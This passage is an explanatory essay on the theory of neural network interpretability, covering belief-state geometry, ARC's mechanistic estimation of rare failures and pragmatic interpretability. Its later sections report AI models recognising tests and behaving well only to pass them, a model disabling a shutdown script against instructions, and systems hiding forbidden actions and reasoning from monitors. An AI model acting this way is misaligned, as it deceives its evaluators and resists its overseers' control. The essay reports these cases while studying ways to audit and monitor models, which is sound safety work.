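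A second source repeatedly produced two random bits and then their exclusive-or. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The researchers found the predicted arrangement of beliefs only when they combined the activations from all the layers. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while differences in next-symbol predictions accounted for only 31%. The prediction about the arrangement could easily have failed, because someone had built a transformer by hand that solves this task without representing the beliefs linearly.

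Here the summary variable came from a theory, and researchers knew its values before they looked inside the network. However, the sources had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. For ordinary language, nobody can calculate the ideal beliefs, and representing them would take far more dimensions than a model has. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the networks use these representations to update their beliefs.

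Later work suggests that a model might use fewer dimensions by tracking independent sources separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent sources, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, into a single stream with 432 symbols, without marking which part of a symbol came from which source. Tracking every combination of hidden states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each source separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. Nearly all of the variation in the trained network's activations fell within about 10 dimensions. When the researchers made the sources depend on one another, networks still began by tracking them separately, even though this made their predictions worse. They used more dimensions only gradually.

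*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for similar structures in large pretrained language models. Only one group of features passed both a prediction test and an intervention test, and the paper describes its findings as preliminary.

### The same dispute in neuroscience

The belief-state experiments describe a pattern across many activations but reveal little about how individual neurons connect. Neuroscientists disagree about whether such a description can explain thought. The Sherringtonian view explains thought by tracing signals from neuron to neuron through specific connections, as the physiologist Charles Sherrington did for reflexes. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it through spaces of activity across whole populations of neurons and treats the wiring as secondary.

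The Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views each give an account of how a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving. In the Sherringtonian account, neurons in one area detect motion and pass signals to neurons in another, whose activity climbs until the monkey decides. In the Hopfieldian account, researchers plot the activity of many neurons as a point in a space with one axis for the strength of the motion and another for the choice. The decision is the path that point takes through the space.

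Some Hopfieldians have argued that populations of neurons must compute exclusive-or because single neurons cannot, but this argument is weak. A neuron with input weights of 1 and −1 can compute it by firing whenever the weighted sum is far enough from zero in either direction, and experimenters have observed exclusive-or in single human neurons. A better argument is that having a separate circuit for every such distinction would be very impractical.

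Researchers who trace circuits in language models are close to the Sherringtonian view, and those who study belief states are closer to the Hopfieldian one. Causal abstraction doesn't favour either, because its variables can correspond to single neurons or to directions across thousands of them. Artificial networks are much better than brains for comparing the two approaches, since experimenters can record and change every activation.

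### What evidence a general claim needs

Whichever units researchers choose, they can easily claim more than their experiments show. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims by the kind of causal evidence they need, using a language model's refusal of harmful requests as their example.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusal | We can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer helps to produce it |
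| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The layer affects refusal under the conditions tested | Whether this is the main mechanism, and whether it works against new attacks |
| On one prompt that tricked the model, a particular change would have made it refuse | An explanation of that case | What would happen on other prompts |

By this standard, the 2024 belief-state experiments provide evidence of the first kind. Interchange interventions provide the second, for the inputs that researchers try.

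More experiments of the same kind may not support a general claim, because several explanations may fit all of them. For example, if the sentiment and the topic of a text always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can separate a "sentiment" variable from a "topic" one. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state exactly what they are measuring, which changes to the network they have in mind, and which rival explanations their evidence can't rule out. Researchers also need to say what must stay the same for the result to carry over to new cases. Stating these things would make it much easier to recognise a theory of levels, though it wouldn't produce one.

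*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes that we prefer the shortest explanation that fits. To fit, an explanation must describe each part accurately enough for us to reconstruct what the part does, and the descriptions must combine to give the behaviour of the whole. The original neurons and layers may be a poor way to divide the network up, so the paper also proposes "compressive refinement", which reorganises a network into simpler parts without changing what it computes. In our disguised tent network, this could mean undoing the scaling of each neuron and replacing the ten layers with one description of T and an instruction to apply it ten times.

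The proposal allows a small error in each part, and how much these errors affect the output depends on the network. In the tent network, each copy of T can double the error in its input, so an error of 0.001 in the first copy's output could grow to about 0.5 after the other nine copies, half the range of possible outputs.

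## The view that explanations should be written for algorithms, not for people

Causal models, feature descriptions and attribution graphs are all meant for people to read. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that networks generally contain mathematical structure too complex for anyone to fully understand. ARC would instead write the explanation in a formal language, and an algorithm would use it to predict what the network does.

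An explanation written for an algorithm could be as large as the network and just as unreadable. It wouldn't count as a macro-level description, because it needn't have fewer variables than the network has weights. The weights already determine every output, but only one input at a time. To find out how often a network makes a certain mistake, we normally have to run it on many inputs and count. ARC wants an algorithm that works out such averages from the network's structure, even if no person could follow the working.

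In *AlgZoo*, ARC treats an explanation of a trained model as an estimate of the model's loss, deduced from its weights. Researchers can then grade an explanation by how accurate the estimate is and how long it takes to compute, without first agreeing on what a feature is. The summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* suggests this approach could lead to a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

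### Failures too rare to sample

ARC wants these averages mainly for safety. Suppose a detector reads an AI model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The detector's average over all inputs is then the probability of a catastrophe, and engineers could train the model to reduce it. ARC concedes that a capable enough model might fool the detector, but treats this as a separate problem. Ordinary testing estimates the average from a random sample of inputs, so it is a poor way to measure failures too rare to turn up in the sample.

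Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. We would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see it happen once, which would take some 32,000 years at a million runs per second. But we can estimate the probability of each condition separately with about a million runs, then multiply the three estimates, for a total of about three million runs.

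Our estimate assumes that the conditions are independent. Suppose instead that when the first condition holds, the other two also hold one time in a thousand. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher than our estimate, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake. We could learn about the connection only from the internal structure of the model and the detector. ARC calls the example simplistic and expects the structure in real networks to be much more complicated.

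### The matching sampling principle

Sampling is hard to beat because it works for any network. If we average a network's outputs on N random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC conjectures that an algorithm with the right explanation can always do at least as well in the same time, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

Write M_θ for a network with weights θ, π for the explanation, G for the estimation algorithm and ε for the tolerance. In the first version of the principle, every architecture has some G, and every θ has some π no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, such that for every ε > 0:

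1. G takes time of order (1/ε²) × (the time to run M_θ once)
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − the average of M_θ(x) over x)² ≤ ε² × (the variance of M_θ(x) over x)
3. G is mechanistic

The first two conditions give G the running time and accuracy of 1/ε² samples. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 samples.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly it means that G must deduce its estimate from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0 and contains nothing else useful, and G then tries 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. A sampling method would assume these inputs are typical and estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic G would return 100/2ⁿ, where n is the number of bits in an input, because the trials justify changing the estimate only for the inputs it tried. It could return 1 only if the explanation gave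 a reason for the other outputs to be 1 too.

This version of the principle doesn't work, because π can simply contain the answer. Somebody could calculate the average by brute force and write it into π, and G would only have to copy it out. ARC's solution is to split the input into two parts, c and x, and ask for the average over x when c is chosen at random. The second condition becomes

the average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − the average of M_θ(c, x) over x)² ≤ ε² × (the average over c of the variance of M_θ(c, x) over x)

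If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions. That is far too many answers for π to list, so π has to contain something that helps with all the questions.

ARC's argument for the principle is informal. Suppose a simple calculation suggests that a circuit with 100 on-off inputs outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling would detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. ARC reasons that a difference too large to be chance must have a cause in the circuit's structure, an idea close to its computational no-coincidence conjecture. Different parts of the circuit may share inputs, which makes their outputs correlated, and π can record this. Or only ten of the inputs may matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There may be no deeper reason for that figure, but π can list the ten inputs, and G then has time to try every combination.

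These examples make the principle plausible, but they don't cover every kind of structure. The principle would also be hard to refute, because a suitable G may exist for an architecture even if nobody can find it.

An explanation is no use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version, "train and explain". While one algorithm trains the network, another follows every step and builds the explanation. Together they would take roughly twice as much computation as training alone. ARC considers the extra computation small compared with the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

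### Averages through two neurons

A very small network is enough to show how an algorithm can estimate an average without running any inputs. Let z be a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The average of ReLU(z) is s/√(2π), or about 0.399s. The network is

h₁ = ReLU(z)
h₂ = ReLU(−z)
output = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

We can see that h₁ − h₂ always equals z, so the true average output is 0.399s. An algorithm that works forward one layer at a time has only a few summary statistics for h₁ and h₂. It can use them to find the mean and variance of h₁ − h₂ and then treat that difference as normally distributed.

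Each hidden neuron has a mean of 0.399s and a variance of s²/2 − (0.399s)² = 0.341s². The difference therefore has mean 0. If the algorithm treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, their variances add to 0.682s², which gives a standard deviation of 0.826s. The estimated average output is then 0.399 × 0.826s = 0.329s, about 17% too low.

In fact, h₁ and h₂ are never active together, so their product is always 0 and their covariance is 0 − (0.399s)² = −0.159s². The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, here 0.341s² + 0.341s² + 0.318s² = s². With the correct variance, the estimate is 0.399s, which is exactly right. Sampling would take about 21,000 runs to get a typical error of 1%.

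Updating the averages, variances and covariances at each layer is called covariance propagation. In this example we could work out the covariance directly. For larger networks, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use a series. If two neurons' weighted sums have mean 0, variance s² and covariance C, the covariance of their activations is

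C/4 + C²/(4πs²) + smaller terms

In our example, C = −s², and the first two terms give −0.170s². The estimate of the average output is then 0.403s, which is already close to the true average. The series works better in wide random networks because, with n neurons per layer, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so the later terms soon become negligible.

Covariances aren't always enough, though. Suppose we feed h₁ on its own into another ReLU. The ReLU leaves h₁ unchanged because h₁ is never negative, so the average is still 0.399s. But a bell curve with the same mean and variance as h₁ is below zero about a quarter of the time. Setting those negative values to zero gives an estimate of 0.485s.

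To correct this, the algorithm needs a measure of how lopsided h₁ is. Cumulants are a series of statistics that include this. The first-order ones are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the third-order ones measure lopsidedness and relations among three neurons at once. All cumulants from the third order up are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. Cumulant propagation carries these higher-order cumulants forward too, up to a chosen order.

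ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes this general method as alternating between deduction, which carries out one step of the computation exactly, and projection, which simplifies the result before it gets too complicated. Projection is a kind of coarse-graining with an explicit rule for what to keep. It works best in wide networks, because each neuron adds up many activations from the layer before, and lopsidedness fades in such sums, as we saw with the row of random numbers.

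### The results for random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the method on networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and must estimate that network's average output. This differs from the problem Jacot and colleagues solved with the neural tangent kernel, which describes what all very wide random networks have in common.

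Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough tolerance ε, their best algorithm gets the squared error down to order ε² in time of order n/ε², where n is the network's width. Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², so the algorithm is faster by a factor of n. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU, which is not a polynomial. The algorithm is faster because it stores the cumulants compactly. A full table of third-order cumulants for 256 neurons has 256³ entries, about 17 million, but the algorithm can store the same information in a form whose size grows with the square of the width.

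The algorithms did better than sampling on networks with 4 hidden layers of 256 neurons, at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With 2 hidden layers, the advantage was around 1,000-fold. With 8 hidden layers, the algorithms did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

The theory also predicted that if the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error should fall like 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. With K = 3, doubling the width should divide the squared error by 8. The measurements agreed at large widths. They also confirmed that some details of the algorithm were essential, because without them the error stopped falling with width. One such detail was to avoid using the truncated series for a neuron's covariance with itself, which doesn't shrink as the network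 gets wider.

To study rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input is above 3. Their algorithm used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples. If an event has probability p, the typical error of an estimate from N samples is about p/√(Np). Once p is below 1/N, this error is larger than p, so guessing zero would be more accurate. With N = 5,695 and p at a hundredth of 1/N, or about 1 in 570,000, sampling's typical error is ten times p, while the algorithm's was under 30% of p. The algorithm continued to beat the other methods tested until p was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N.

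This is good evidence that an algorithm can estimate the probability of rare events without any examples of them. However, the events here are single neurons crossing a threshold in a random network, where the activations nearly follow a bell curve. A rare failure in a trained model could come from a mechanism that is inactive on almost all inputs, like the hidden second term in our earlier example of a dropped detail.

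The algorithms have trouble with deep networks, even random ones. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, with L layers, the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, so a third-order method could have 64 times the squared error in a network four times as deep. They also don't know how to match sampling for narrow networks when the required accuracy is very high. Although the algorithms need less arithmetic than sampling, ARC acknowledges in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that they often take longer to run, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

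### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a competition to improve on these algorithms. Contestants wrote programs that received the weights of random networks and estimated the average activations in the last layer, within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. They could use any method, including sampling, but ARC said in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it.

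After a warm-up with 8 layers, the first main round used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons each, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). The budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary samples. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods at this depth "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

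The most detailed account of these methods is *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey of the published entries made with help from a language model. Several leading entries used carefully chosen inputs instead of random ones. One popular set had 66,048 input directions, spread as evenly as possible and arranged in opposite pairs. In one team's tests, random inputs gave 2.36 times the squared error of a similar set. The team's new cumulant method had 77% less error than ARC's third-order method, but still about eight times the error of the evenly spread inputs. The team did better by correcting a sampled estimate with cumulants calculated partway through the network, which reduced the estimate's error by 17.6%.

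The first version of jamesrahenry's census reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. jamesrahenry also compared a simple analytic method with plain sampling at different widths and depths. Sampling overtook the analytic method before 24 layers at width 64, but only at 48 or more layers at width 1,024. The two were about equal at the contest's own width and depth. These results roughly fit Wu and colleagues' theory, which, like the contest results, favours analytic methods when networks are wide and not too deep.

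For the second round, which closed in October 2026, AIcrowd switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. That is a reasonable way to encourage research on them, but if they won that round, it wouldn't show that they are better for random networks in general.

The first round doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, because the principle is about the best possible algorithm, not the best one that contestants found in a couple of months. But it makes ARC's confidence harder to share for deep networks. It also shows how much depends on the missing definition of "mechanistic". As a rough guide, ARC suggests checking whether a method avoids random sampling. A method that uses a fixed set of evenly spread inputs passes this check, and constructing the set takes a good deal of mathematics, but the method still assumes that a small set of inputs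 represents all the others.

### What is missing for trained networks

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so random networks are the base case. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. ARC doesn't have this step yet and expects it to be much harder than the base case.

The algorithm for random networks can ignore high-order cumulants because they are small, but training can make particular ones large. With two random on-off inputs and their exclusive-or, any two of the three values are independent, so the covariances are all zero and only a third-order cumulant reveals the connection. Parity extends exclusive-or to more inputs, and equals 1 when an odd number of them are on. For 19 random inputs and their parity, no connection shows up below the 20th order. A complete table of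 20th-order cumulants for 256 neurons would have about 10³⁰ different entries, so the algorithm could never track them all and would need a way to identify the one that matters.

ARC hopes the explanation could supply this information. One idea is to treat the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution. That distribution would describe what training has changed, and the methods that work for random weights would handle the rest. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. In 2025 it also reported substantial progress on a simpler case, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. The explanation for such a network would contain coefficients that describe it as a polynomial. The algorithm would then have to sum an infinite series built from those coefficients, and ARC was still looking for an efficient way to do this.

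The inputs are another obstacle. Wu and colleagues use inputs drawn from a bell curve, whose cumulants they know exactly. Ordinary text has no known formula for its distribution, only examples, and Wu and colleagues list this as an open problem. Board games and formal mathematics may be easier, because their rules can define the possible inputs exactly.

If researchers could solve these problems, they could train networks on the estimated average loss instead of the loss on examples. Ordinary gradient descent can't correct a dangerous mistake that never comes up during training, but an estimate might still include it. In a first test, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a randomly weighted network of width 16 without using any examples. The method worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees apply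 only to random weights, and the smaller network's weights stop being random as soon as training begins.

ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 weights each, partly to show how much work remains. By ARC's standard, the field isn't close to fully understanding even these models. ARC argues that explaining a model with a few hundred weights will probably have to become fairly easy before anyone can explain a language model with billions.

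## The case that no such theory is needed, or that none is possible

ARC would accept explanations as large as the network itself. Some researchers doubt that any short explanation exists for a network that does something as complicated as recognising objects. Others leave that question open and argue that we can make AI systems safer without a complete explanation. These claims need separate answers, because whether a theory is possible doesn't determine whether we need one.

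### Too many facts to compress

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training it has millions of weights. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) concludes that for now we understand such a network best through its recipe (the architecture, loss function and learning rule). We can teach the recipe to students and change it to build other networks. Most of the remaining information in the trained network comes from the data, and Lillicrap and Kording doubt that it can be compressed much.

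Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows just three rules can be unbeatable. For Go, they estimate 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible games by counting 800 moves with 100 options each. Advice that eliminates half of these games still leaves about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷. They think the rules of good Go are heavy-tailed, so after we learn any small number of them, the rest still matter a great deal.

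Suppose a million rules contribute to a player's skill in the proportions 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The ten best rules supply only about 20% of the total, and the best thousand about 52%. If each rule instead contributed half as much as the one before, the best ten would supply 99.9%. A short theory could work well in the second case but not in the first.

Object recognition may be more like the first case, because people recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and much of what they know about them is arbitrary. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns often hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones. We can't derive any of these facts from a principle.

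The arbitrary facts a network has learned set a minimum length for any complete description of it, but that minimum may be far below the length of its list of weights. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 images with random labels, each equally likely to be any of ten classes. Even given the images, no theory can specify every label in fewer than 50,000 × log₂10 bits on average, or about 166,000. The weights of one of these networks take up about 53 million bits, over 300 times as many. Nobody knows how much of what a language model has learned is arbitrary.

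Lillicrap and Kording also report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, though they cite a possible exception. Printed at 100 numbers to a page, that many would fill a thousand pages. They stress that people can't understand even the compressed networks.

They also reject the comparison with a gas, at least for brains. The atoms of a gas are identical and soon lose any trace of their past, but each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of everything since birth. The objection applies reasonably well to trained networks, whose neurons start out statistically alike but end up with different functions.

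One weakness of the recipe is that it's long once we include the data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether we are "doomed to carry around the full ImageNet dataset" in any description of how vision works. The training images take up more than 100 gigabytes. AlexNet, which was trained on them, has about 60 million weights, which fit into roughly a quarter of a gigabyte. By length alone, the weights are a much better description. The review suggests looking for properties that good sets of weights share, though when it appeared, the main thing anyone knew about good weights was that optimisation could find them.

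The recipe also doesn't tell us which steps a particular network uses. Lillicrap and Kording thought that without the recipe, the weights were of limited use except on the exact task the network had learned. That claim has not held up well. Engineers now routinely fine-tune released weights for new tasks, and researchers changed a model's answer in a predictable way by swapping Texas features for California ones, without referring to the model's training.

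A network can also use a long list of facts in a simple way, just as a long dictionary needs only short instructions for looking up a word. Induction heads, for example, continue repeated text whatever the words are. Lillicrap and Kording themselves suggest dividing an account of the brain into compact principles and incompressible data, although they would look for the principles in learning and development. They also allow that people may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, or prove that it can't be done. Their argument is convincing against a short working model of everything a network has learned, but much weaker against a short account of how the network uses what it has learned.

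### Computational irreducibility

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram is pessimistic for a more general reason. A process is computationally irreducible if the quickest way to find out what it will do is to carry out every step. Wolfram's usual examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule.

Under Rule 90, each cell becomes the exclusive-or of its two neighbours. Under Rule 30, each cell becomes the exclusive-or of its left-hand neighbour and a bit that is 1 if the cell, its right-hand neighbour, or both are 1, and 0 otherwise. Both start from a single 1.

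| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 000010000 |
| 1 | 000101000 | 000111000 |
| 2 | 001000100 | 001100100 |
| 3 | 010101010 | 011011110 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

We can find how many 1s Rule 90 produces at step n without working out the earlier steps. The number is 2 raised to the number of 1s in n when n is written in binary. For example, 1,000 in binary is 1111101000, which has six 1s, so there are 2⁶ = 64 at step 1,000. The tent network has a similar shortcut, because ten copies of T give the distance from 1,024x to the nearest even number. Rule 30 is hardly more complicated than Rule 90, but it has no known formula of this kind, so we find its pattern at step 1,000 by working through the 999 steps before it.

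Wolfram argues in *What’s Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) that training mostly finds computations of the second sort. In one experiment, each cell could follow either of two rules at each step, and the goal was to arrange the rules so that the pattern died out after exactly 50 steps. Wolfram's program repeatedly switched one cell's rule at random and kept the change if it didn't make things worse. It reached the goal by a different route each time, and most of the solutions had no recognisable design. A person can easily construct a simple solution by using the second rule once, in the right place, but the program normally didn't find it.

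Wolfram then trained a larger array to approximate a simple mathematical function. After 50,000 random changes it came close, again without any identifiable mechanism. Wolfram concludes that machine learning picks out complicated behaviour that happens to perform the task. We may find "pockets" where a shortcut exists, but he doesn't expect a general mathematical science of machine learning.

These experiments are a poor guide to what happens when the data have structure. Dying after exactly 50 steps is an arbitrary goal, so there was little structure for the arrays to reflect. When Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sources with a known structure, they found the arrangement of activations they had calculated beforehand. Failing to see a mechanism also isn't strong evidence that there is none. For example, the tent network looks disordered if we give each neuron its own scaling factor.

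Irreducibility also limits exact prediction more than it limits summaries. In the long runs of Rule 30 that people have computed, about half the cells in the central column are 1s, though nobody has a formula for the individual cells. One pass through a neural network's layers takes a fixed number of steps, usually few enough that we can run them. Irreducibility would be a bigger problem when a language model generates thousands of words, each based on the ones before, because a small early difference may change everything after it.

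A related worry comes from the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. No algorithm can work out, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Some people take results like this to mean that we can know what a network does but never much about how. But a network with a fixed number of layers always stops, so this result doesn't apply to it directly, though the questions we care about could still take impractically long to answer. Another mathematical model of computation may also suit neural networks better, so the Turing machine's limitations are a weak reason to give up on all such models.

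### What learning mechanics can answer

Sceptics can also point out that after decades of work, theory has little influence on daily practice, and engineers still train networks with methods they found largely by trial and error. Simon and colleagues concede this, but in their account theorists spent much of that time on other questions. Theorists first asked what simple models could represent, and later when such models would do well on new data, and they answered both questions well. Large networks then turned out to learn structured internal representations, with striking regularities across tasks, which classical theory had not set out to explain.

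Simon and colleagues compare neural networks with aeroplanes, which engineers first built by trial and error and by imitating nature. The theory of aerodynamics came later, and it improved the aeroplanes and explained how birds fly. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a theory has failed if it comes late. But the aeroplane, like the steam engine, was chosen as an example because a theory did arrive.

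Critics also complain that theorists study models too primitive for us to learn anything from them about modern networks. Simon and colleagues reply by comparing these models to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists solved exactly and then used to think about harder systems. We have to test case by case whether what we learn from a simple model applies to more complex networks, as Saxe and colleagues did with linear networks and Chizat and colleagues did with lazy ones.

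Sceptics may also think that equations for individual weights are far too detailed to explain anything we would call intelligence. Learning mechanics starts from those equations but looks for laws about aggregates, such as the sharpness of the loss. Simon and colleagues expect these laws to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, and accept that in exchange for a simple account of realistic ones. Looking for aggregate laws answers the objection about detail but not Lillicrap and Kording's objection, because an accurate law about aggregates can still leave out everything a network has learned about a subject such as balloons.

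### Pragmatic interpretability

Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team that once hoped to reverse-engineer networks more or less completely. In December 2025, he and seven colleagues announced a new approach in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They would choose problems that matter for the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks) and measure progress on "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a future problem. They would try the simplest method first and use a complicated one only if that failed.

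Their main example is work by Anthropic's interpretability team on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. The researchers recorded its activations on one prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user, then subtracted one set from the other to get a steering vector.

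With only three activations, the method might look like this:

- activations when the prompt is about a test: (4, 1, 2)
- activations when the prompt is about a real user: (1, 1, 3)
- steering vector, the first minus the second: (3, 0, −1)

If the activations during a later test are (5, 2, 2), subtracting the vector changes them to (2, 2, 3), which should make the model less likely to treat the situation as a test. In Sonnet 4.5, subtracting such a vector partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

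The best vector required only a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, though researchers had spent years on them, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for concepts like this one. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda said that the pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless here. The vector might itself have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it might have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge this possible confound but think it unlikely.

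The team learned a similar lesson from its own work on sparse autoencoders. In early 2024 it tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately, but nobody knew what a given amount of error meant for understanding a model. The researchers learned more when they tried to use the autoencoders' features. They had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features also worked poorly for making models forget chosen knowledge, though they worked well for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a person.

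In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. They did not examine the model's activations. A later study by the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown with the clearer prompt, so confusion may not explain every such case.

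The approach can also lead to a fairly general explanation. Two researchers working with the team compared a reasoning model with its base model. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders. The base model could reconsider too, but timed it poorly. The researchers then let the base model write the answer and used the reasoning model only to signal when to reconsider, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The resulting explanation, that training taught the model when to reconsider, is a short, testable statement about billions of weights, and the researchers found it without tracing a circuit.

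Nanda's team no longer aims for complete reverse engineering or measures success by reconstruction error. It still studies activations and wants to understand models, provided that the understanding leads to predictions it can test. It also continues curiosity-driven projects, although it tries to judge them after about two weeks. The team describes ambitious reverse engineering as one bet among several and doesn't want everyone to stop pursuing it. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast in September 2025, reported more starkly that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

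The strategy depends on the team's views about timing and feedback. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five. It also thinks that research with frequent feedback makes faster progress, even on long-term problems. People who reject both views have little reason to follow the team's advice.

The examples support a narrower conclusion than "no theory is needed". To make a steering vector, we have to know which concept to look for, and the people testing Sonnet 4.5 already suspected that it could tell when it was being tested. In the shutdown case, the model had written down its reasoning. An easy method that depends on written reasoning may stop working if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

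### Working from the top down

A steering vector is a top-down tool. To find one, researchers start from a concept or behaviour and look for a matching pattern in the activations as a whole, without first identifying the parts that produce it. If we judge a theory by whether it predicts and controls what a model does, we may not need to know the parts.

Top-down research can also find variables that nobody chose in advance. Google DeepMind's researchers describe a project that began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. After a month or two of exploration, the researchers found that the direction along which certain activations varied most seemed to measure how strongly the model was playing the Assistant. They could then ask whether keeping that measure high made the model harder to trick. A single number describing a model's character would be a macro-level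 variable, though it leaves out almost everything else the model does.

By December 2026, Anthropic's team had moved in the same direction. Lindsey writes that the team's main project had been a complete account of how networks work, built from interpretable components. The team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models are doing at several levels of abstraction. It still does some basic science, including studying how training generalises.

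Part of the reason is that models have become harder to monitor from the outside. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking". So in arguing for nearer-term work, Lindsey also argues against relying on written reasoning, which had been enough in the shutdown investigation a year earlier.

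*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for looking inside a model. The natural language autoencoder is built from two copies of the model under study. The first turns a vector of activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. The researchers trained both together to make the rebuilt vector as accurate as possible. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, with text in the middle instead of a long list of feature strengths.

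Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped auditors find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, which the researchers checked with other methods. AI agents with access to the tool also did better than those with the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. However, the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. If the second copy can accurately rebuild the activations from the text, the text must carry information about them, but that copy might read the text differently from a person.

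*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay critical of Nanda's approach, adds that we can't trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the description may include thoughts the model never had. Olah had earlier warned about working from the top down, because a classifier can find dogs' heads in a layer with no dog's-head detector. Auditors can still use these descriptions to decide where to look, as long as they confirm what they find another way.

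### The defence of full understanding

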